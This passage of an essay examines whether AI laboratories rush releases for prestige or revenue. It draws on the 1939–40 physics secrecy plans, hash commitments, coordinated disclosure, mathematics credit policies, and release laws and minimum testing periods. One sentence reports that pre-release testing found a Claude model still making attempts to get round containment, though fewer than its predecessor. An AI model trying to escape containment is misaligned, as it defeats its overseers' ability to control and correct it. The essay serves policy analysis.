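The prices look like competition for customers. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the financial software company Ramp, told Nolan (2026, *What AI slowdown?*) that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war that was making it harder for them to profit. Willison adds that the price war had not yet affected their most capable models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which both still cost $10 and $50. Companies competing mainly for prestige would be more likely to compete over their best models than their cheaper ones.

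The wish for revenue explains the timing less well. A business may take weeks to change suppliers, so OpenAI would probably have lost few customers by waiting until the next day. Launching the same day kept Anthropic from having the news to itself, which might have helped OpenAI's sales as well as its standing. The two companies may also have chosen the date independently. Nobody can train and test a model in an hour, so Anthropic's launch could only have affected when OpenAI released models it had already finished.

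There is no sign that Anthropic cut its testing to meet the release date. Riley reports that METR and another outside group examined Opus 5.5 before release, and that Anthropic found the model made 85 per cent fewer attempts to get round containment than Opus 5 did.

### Share listings and theorems

On 28 May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and released Claude Opus 4.8, according to the news aggregator TensorFeed. The valuation put it ahead of OpenAI, which was reportedly valued at $852 billion. Anthropic filed confidentially for a share listing on 1 June. The first AI laboratory to list has a financial advantage, because investors who want shares in such a company have no other to choose from yet. But investors also have to guess at profits many years away, and they rely partly on a laboratory's reputation to do so. Its valuation then becomes a public ranking,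 which may impress recruits and customers.

A company that cared only about money could have chosen to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, as OpenAI did. The effort looks like better evidence of a wish for prestige because no customer paid for it and OpenAI did not plan to claim the prize. But even at the higher estimate of $15 million, it cost less than 0.002 per cent of OpenAI's valuation. If the publicity raised that valuation by 0.01 per cent, it repaid the cost more than five times over.

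Prestige would still matter in such a company. As long as firsts impress investors and talented recruits, its managers have a financial reason to bring announcements forward, so prestige affects the dates even if nobody in charge wants it for its own sake. The best evidence that people also hurry when little money is at stake comes from outside the industry, from Hill and Stein's study of structural biologists.

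### Do releases cluster?

If laboratories time their releases to match or upstage one another, the dates should cluster. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, predicts this from a model in which two firms each want to release just before the other. Qi says four AI models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic came out within six days in November 2025 and treats this as confirmation, but the dates in the paper run from the 12th to the 24th. Qi does not test whether the releases could have clustered by chance, and no published study seems to have done so.

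A rough calculation suggests that the November releases could have fallen so close together by chance. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) estimates how often eight leading laboratories improve on their previous test scores, and finds typical intervals of 2.6 to 4.8 months. Suppose each laboratory releases an important model at random times, on average every three and a half months. Four particular laboratories would then all release models within twelve days of one another about once in fifty years. But there are 70 ways to choose four laboratories from eight, so some group of four would do it slightly more than once a year. Qi chose the November releases after they had happened, so the rate for any four laboratories is the fairer comparison.

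As releases become more frequent, more of them also fall on the same day by chance. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) tracks ten large laboratories and finds that the average gap between releases shrank to four days in two years. At that pace, about one release in five would share its date with another by chance.

Real clustering could also have causes other than rivalry. Companies save launches for their conferences and avoid holidays. They also buy the same hardware, and laboratories that receive new chips at about the same time may start and finish their next training runs together. TensorFeed reports that Nvidia planned to deliver its Vera Rubin systems through Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in the second half of 2026. Researchers looking for the effect of rivalry would need to adjust for both launch calendars and hardware deliveries.

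Some clusters of releases look like reactions. In April 2024, after Meta announced that Llama 3 was coming, OpenAI, Google and Mistral updated their models within hours of each other, according to IAPP's *Domino effect of Big Tech AI model updates* (2024). The three companies must have had their updates nearly ready, so Meta's news could have moved the dates only slightly.

A race for market share may not even produce clusters of releases. In Qi's numerical example, the first firm to release takes 70 per cent of the market. A firm earns about 0.15 units if it releases an early, poor model at the same moment as its rival, and about 0.21 if it lets the rival go first and keeps improving its own model. A firm that has lost first place should therefore take its time. A same-day reply makes more sense if the firm wants a share of the attention, or if its model is finished and it has no reason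 to wait.

### Evidence that would separate the motives

Internal documents would be the most direct evidence of motive. If managers discussed contracts when choosing a release date, that would point to revenue, while discussion of headlines or a rival's announcement would point to prestige. Nadella's texts urging Altman to start selling ChatGPT subscriptions point to revenue, but few such records are public.

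Researchers could also look at what a laboratory gives up. A laboratory that wants credit has a reason to publish a cheaper training method, even if keeping it secret would earn more money. If OpenAI had turned away paying customers to free computers for the Navier–Stokes effort, that would be stronger evidence of a wish for prestige than the cost of the effort alone. Researchers could also look at what laboratories do after a rival succeeds. A company can still win customers after a competitor launches a product, but proving a theorem second earns much less credit, so a laboratory that mainly wants credit should often abandon a problem once someone else has solved it. This is hard to check because outsiders seldom hear about abandoned work.

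A poorly tested model does the same harm whether its maker hurried for prestige or for revenue, and a rule requiring adequate tests before release would help in either case. The motive matters more for policies that try to reduce the reward for being first. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for models with published weights, because these reduce the first firm's hold on the market. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow down. This works when laboratories want revenue, but a laboratory that wants credit earns it by publishing, so it would still want to make the discovery first.

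Waiting periods have a similar weakness. Qi considers a law that makes a firm wait between announcing a finished model and releasing it, and forbids changes in the meantime. Firms then announce sooner to keep their place in the race. In Qi's example, a wait half as long as the usual development time lowers the quality of the released model from 32 to 17 per cent of the maximum. Prestige makes early announcements more likely, because a firm can gain it on the day of the announcement. If the firm may keep improving the model while it waits, the problem disappears and the released model is better than it would have been without the law.

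## Ways to keep the credit while delaying disclosure

People have less reason to hurry if they cannot lose the credit by waiting. Nuclear physicists tried to arrange this in the spring of 1939 and failed, but succeeded a year later with much the same plan.

### Szilard's appeal in 1939

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons, particles found in atomic nuclei. If each split, or fission, released two or more new neutrons, those could split further atoms in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, had feared such a reaction for more than five years. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard tried to keep the crucial measurements from Nazi Germany. When he first suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University,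 Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume the worst and take precautions.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot, who was working on fission in Paris, that the research might lead to bombs. He promised to cable if physicists in America agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski now knew they had a competitor. No cable had come by March, when they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

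The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. They finished their papers on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then argued for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted that he was outnumbered and asked the journal to delay publication.

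On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that the journals' records would show who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, as did a competing group in Washington. Niels Bohr, the most eminent physicist asked, doubted that the plan would work but went along with it.

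The French team had several reasons to refuse. Joliot believed in open science. His team thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and expected private copies of papers to reach Germany anyway. They also doubted that everybody would keep to an unprecedented agreement that, as far as they knew, was proposed by two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. If somebody else published first, the French would lose the credit, and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power.

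An American news release made matters worse by reporting that the French had merely confirmed a discovery made in Washington, though the Washington group had seen only the few neutrons that appear seconds after fission. On 7 April Joliot cabled that his opinion was "to publish now". *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, instead attributes his decision to a letter that the *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans joined the plan. In both versions, Joliot thought others had already broken the silence.

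A date of receipt would have protected Joliot against rivals who followed the plan, but not against an outsider who published first. It also would not have impressed a French official who wanted to see results before paying for more. Szilard thought competition could help the plan. He argued that Joliot would eventually have to join if Columbia held back its own results while reading his. Fermi was not convinced, and Columbia gave up and published after Joliot refused.

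The French published their next result on 22 April, estimating that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits this publication with starting government-supported research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Some of that research would probably have begun soon anyway, because fission itself was public knowledge and newspapers were already writing about bombs.

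### Why the journals succeeded in 1940

Once the war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans did not. Szilard began by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* his calculations for a uranium-carbon reactor and asked the editors not to print them until he sent a telegram. They returned a card acknowledging receipt. He also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet established their reputations.

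Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to hold back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. George Pegram, a senior colleague, persuaded Fermi to keep it secret. German physicists later got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the right figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is hard to establish, because Germany put far fewer resources into its reactor work than America did.

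In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley on neptunium, a step towards making plutonium for a bomb. Its authors had not seen the connection. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and American editors agreed to the physicist Gregory Breit's proposal to send papers on fission to his committee, which was part of the National Research Council. The committee would pass sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and eventually publish them with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. *Gregory Breit*, an interview (Weart, 1975), names Frank Jewett, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, as head of the wider publications committee.

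Glenn Seaborg, Edwin McMillan and two colleagues submitted the first report of plutonium in January 1941, and the *Physical Review* received a second paper confirming it in March. Both appeared in April 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes letters in which the editor, John Tate, discussed releasing 18 withheld papers. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so they kept the credit despite the five-year delay.

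The failed plan of 1939 had also recorded dates of receipt, so protecting priority cannot explain why the second plan worked. By the time of the second plan, the danger had become much more obvious. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier, but the country was now "essentially on a war basis". The scheme needed a few American editors to cooperate, and nearly all important American physics papers went through Tate's office. An American physicist who held back a paper could therefore be fairly confident that colleagues were doing the same. The proposal also came from an established institution, and researchers who needed the results could still see them.

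Nobody had set an end date for the delay. The papers came out seven months after the war ended. By then Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, thought further delay would harm research, but he still wanted Tate to consult officials because of what he called "spy scare hysteria". The lack of publications also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission research had disappeared from American journals, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

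### Credit for coming second

A journal can weaken the reward for publishing first without keeping any results secret. In 2018 *PLOS Biology* announced that it would consider a scooped paper if the authors submitted it within six months of the rival's publication. Its editors do not count the earlier paper against the later one, which they value as independent confirmation. Several other journals have similar policies.

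Giving partial credit to scientists who lose a priority race reduces the pressure to rush. Journal editors are well placed to give it, since their decisions seem to explain most of the citations that scooped authors lost in Hill and Stein's study. But *PLOS Biology*'s policy doesn't help authors who had hoped to publish in *Science*, and scientists can't be sure while they are still working that the editors will accept their paper. There seems to be no published study of whether the policy has led anyone to take more time.

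The policy would do little for AI laboratories, which do not need an editor's permission to announce a result or release a model. Newspapers could cover the second laboratory's work as news, but they have no reason to promise this in advance.

### Sealed envelopes and hashes

In October 1939, with France at war, Joliot, Halban and Kowarski deposited a sealed description of a chain reaction with the French Academy of Sciences. The Academy opened it after the war. Mathematicians can now do something similar without an academy by publishing a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good method nobody can work backwards to the file or make another file with the same hash. The author publishes the hash now and the file later, and anyone can check that they match. If the content is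 easy to guess, the author first adds random characters to the file so that nobody can test guesses against the hash.

In September 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted an essay by a mathematician whose friend had used AI to prove a significant result in metric geometry. The friend was losing sleep because he needed a few days to check and rewrite the proof, and someone else might ask an AI the same question first. The mathematician suggested posting a hash on Twitter, which he called "obviously a crazy thing to do" but perhaps the best of several bad options.

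A hash could have given the friend those few days, but only if colleagues gave credit by the date of the hash rather than the date of publication. A hash shows that someone had a file but doesn't show that the proof in it is correct, though the author could have Lean check the proof first. A more serious problem is that an author could use a hash to claim priority and then withhold the result for years while others waste time on it. Mathematicians could prevent this by ignoring any hash whose author does not publish the file within, say, six months.

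The author also has to keep quiet about the subject. OpenAI would have learned much the same thing from a public hash labelled "Navier–Stokes" as from the rumour that made it start its agents. An unlabelled hash would not start a race, though nobody could check it until the author revealed the hashed text.

OpenAI used an easier way to claim credit early when it announced results without publishing them. Its 21 September post, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, said that its new model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. For about two weeks, mathematicians did not know whether a problem they were working on was among them. Publishing a hash of each proof would have let OpenAI show later that it already had the proofs, but it would not have told those mathematicians whether their problems had been solved.

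### Software flaws and joint announcements

People who find software flaws can already get credit for a discovery while withholding the details. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the software's maker, allows a fixed period for repair, often 90 days, and then publishes. The maker usually names the finder. Finders still compete to report first, but they gain nothing by publishing before the repair is ready, and the deadline stops the maker from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

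This works because the delay has a clear purpose, which is to give someone time to repair the flaw. The main danger is that a criminal finds the same flaw in the meantime, which becomes more likely as more people have capable AI. In 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, began a trial of publicly naming the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw. Other companies then know that a repair is coming, but attackers also learn where to look. An AI laboratory that announces a withheld model's abilities faces a similar problem, and has no outside deadline.

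Rivals can also agree to announce together, so that neither risks losing by a day. In June 2000 the publicly funded Human Genome Project and the company Celera, which had been racing to read human DNA, announced their drafts together at the White House. They published their papers in the same week the following February. The agreement let both claim success, but such agreements don't stop other people who want a public event from influencing the date. Neither draft was complete in June, and the organisers reportedly chose the date because it suited President Clinton and the British prime minister.

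OpenAI's attempt to coordinate with Buckmaster failed partly because the two sides could not agree on authorship. The Olympiad organisers' request to wait was also weak, because the laboratories understood it differently and nobody could enforce it. Joint announcements are easiest when two parties already know that both have finished. Before that, each must tell a rival how close it is, which could start the race they want to avoid.

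Companies that agree on dates also risk breaking competition law. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing not to compete over pollution controls and to install new devices only on dates they had all accepted. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge. By the government's account, the agreement delayed cleaner cars by removing the reward for being first. AI laboratories could reasonably reply that they want to delay dangerous products, not safety improvements, but the same release can introduce new dangers and improve safety.

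### Credit for explaining a result

Mathematicians are more worried about unreadable proofs than about early ones. Terence Tao has proposed that some problems should require an explained analysis and not just an answer. Tao complained, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, that people were mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Under his proposal, proving a theorem by computer would not use up the problem, because the credit for explaining the proof would remain available. A laboratory would gain less by publishing overnight if it still had to produce an explanation. Mathematicians could still publish a bare proof, so they would not have to withhold anything useful.

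It is hard to decide what counts as an explanation. A computer can check a proof, but people have to judge whether they understand it, and experts may disagree. AI may also soon write explanations that satisfy most judges, and the race would then move to producing explanations. Newspapers will probably report the first proof of a famous conjecture whatever mathematicians decide to reward.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, has turned similar ideas into specific requests to AI laboratories. OpenAI first approached some of the members about a board of its own, but they set up an independent group that takes no payment from AI companies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It asks laboratories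 to search earlier papers for related ideas and cite them, produce readable versions of their proofs, and help pay for the work of understanding those proofs. It also asks them to disclose, for each batch of results, how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones their models failed to solve.

AGMAI wants laboratories to release significant results as soon as possible, so it is trying to raise the standard of releases without delaying them for long. Its recommendations would have prevented much of the trouble over credit for the Yang–Mills proof, which OpenAI published four weeks later. But it can only give advice, and a laboratory that ignores the advice will still get headlines.

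STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its *Explaining the New Policies* sets out the rules for 2027, which it calls experiments. Each author may submit at most five papers, under their own name. Authors must post every paper publicly, partly so that they submit finished work rather than drafts rushed to meet the deadline. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

Authors also have to record themselves explaining the paper for 20 to 30 minutes. They may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A hasty AI-generated paper therefore takes more work to submit, since at least one author has to understand it. The video was due two weeks after the paper, which is long enough for an expert to learn an AI's proof but probably too short for someone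 new to the field.

The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, perhaps more without new limits, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's public list has 1,665 even with the limits, though there might have been more without them. The committee has yet to see whether the videos improve the talks in June. Public posting also establishes a dated claim before review, so authors who fear being scooped can secure priority without waiting for the conference. However, they still have a reason to post quickly, and a laboratory that does not care about STOC can ignore its rules.

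Universities could reduce the pressure on authors by rewarding other kinds of work. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, calls for changing academic incentives and crediting people who take part in large collaborations. *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (Buckmaster, 2026), written the same month, says the race to be first to solve a famous open problem is over. That may be true for academics, who cannot afford to run 10,000 agents, but a month later Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day.

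### What the law requires before a release

These arrangements all concern credit. Governments can also require companies to take certain steps before a release, whatever their rivals are doing. The table lists the main rules and proposals.

| Rule | What it requires | Status in late 2026 | Who has to take part | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public report on a new frontier model by the time of release | In force since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Sets no testing time; fines of at most $1 million per violation |
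| New York's RAISE Act | Similar reports, and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Congress could override it |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Risk assessment; companies that sign the code normally send regulators a safety report before release | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Anyone offering such a model in the EU; the code binds only signatories | Companies largely judge their own tests |
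| Government testing | Officials examine a model before release | Voluntary in the United States and Britain | Companies that agree to it | Testers depend on companies' goodwill |
| Minimum testing period | A fixed number of days between finishing a model and releasing it | No law sets one | Ideally every frontier developer, including those in China | Those outside can release first |

A duty to report at release stops companies from saving time by publishing the report later. Google and xAI both released models in 2025 weeks before publishing their model cards. A company that did this now in California with a new frontier model would risk a fine. But a company can still comply by running a week of hurried tests and reporting them promptly. California's maximum fine is also less than OpenAI spent on computing for one proof. The European Union can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide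 sales, which is $600 million for a company that sells $20 billion a year.

Congress may replace the state laws. In the summer of 2026 a Democrat and a Republican introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would turn much of the California and New York approach into federal law and permanently stop states from making their own. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi, who had not yet read the whole bill, pointed out that only an official in the Commerce Department could enforce it, so it would go unenforced if that official had no interest in enforcing it. He also objected that it did not require companies to keep catastrophic risk below any particular level.

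He noticed a different weakness in the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their models. The bill covered only models that had already earned a certain amount, so it would not apply to a new model on the day of its launch. Any law about releases could have the same gap if it used past sales to decide which models to cover.

Testing by officials would do more than a report, particularly if they could stop a release. That summer the White House sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for testing that was officially voluntary, though thezvi thought it would be mandatory in practice. Sam Altman told reporters he was open to mandatory testing but said the "right version matters a lot". China already requires companies to register public chatbots before launch, though its checks focus on political content. Government testers may become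 a bottleneck, and officials could favour a company they liked or delay one they did not, which is a plausible worry given the American government's dispute with Anthropic.

### A fixed number of days

A minimum testing period most directly addresses the reward for speed. Suppose one laboratory finishes a model on day 0 and a second finishes on day 10. Good tests take 30 days, but the first laboratory fears its rival will release first, so it releases after five. If both have to test for 30 days, they release on days 30 and 40. The first laboratory still releases first, and both models get proper tests. But a third laboratory that isn't bound by the rule could finish on day 12, test for five days and release on day 17, ahead of both.

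Joliot's team had much the same worry about a rival outside Szilard's plan. A law can partly address this worry by covering everyone who sells in a market, as the European Union's does, so an outsider cannot win customers there by skipping the tests. The outsider could still release its model elsewhere and become famous for being first. If it published the model's weights, people everywhere could download them.

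Companies would also have reasons to follow the rule only in form. They could start the 30-day period with an unfinished version, or call a new model a small update, which the rule might not cover. They could let the 30 days pass with little testing. They might also rush training more, as Qi's model of waiting periods predicts. A regulator could require a testing plan as well as a waiting period, and could let a company repair faults during that period as long as it retested the repaired version.

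Cryptography may help with the first of these tricks. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a way for a company to commit to a particular model and later prove that a given answer came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. If testers examined the committed version, users could check that they were getting the same one. But the proofs would not reveal a second model the company was running in secret.

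A regulator could also adopt the *Physical Review*'s practice of recording the date of receipt. It would record when each laboratory submitted a finished model, keep the date secret during testing, and publish it when the model came out. The laboratory that submitted first would then have official proof of it without having to announce anything early. Scientists and potential recruits might care about that date, though customers would probably notice only the release.

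Laboratories could adopt a minimum period without a law, but competitors that agree to delay their products risk an antitrust case. In the United States they could first ask the Justice Department whether it would object, and European law allows some agreements that restrict competition if consumers benefit enough. A statute is safer because each company then obeys the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. It also gives each company a better reason than Joliot had to believe the others will wait.
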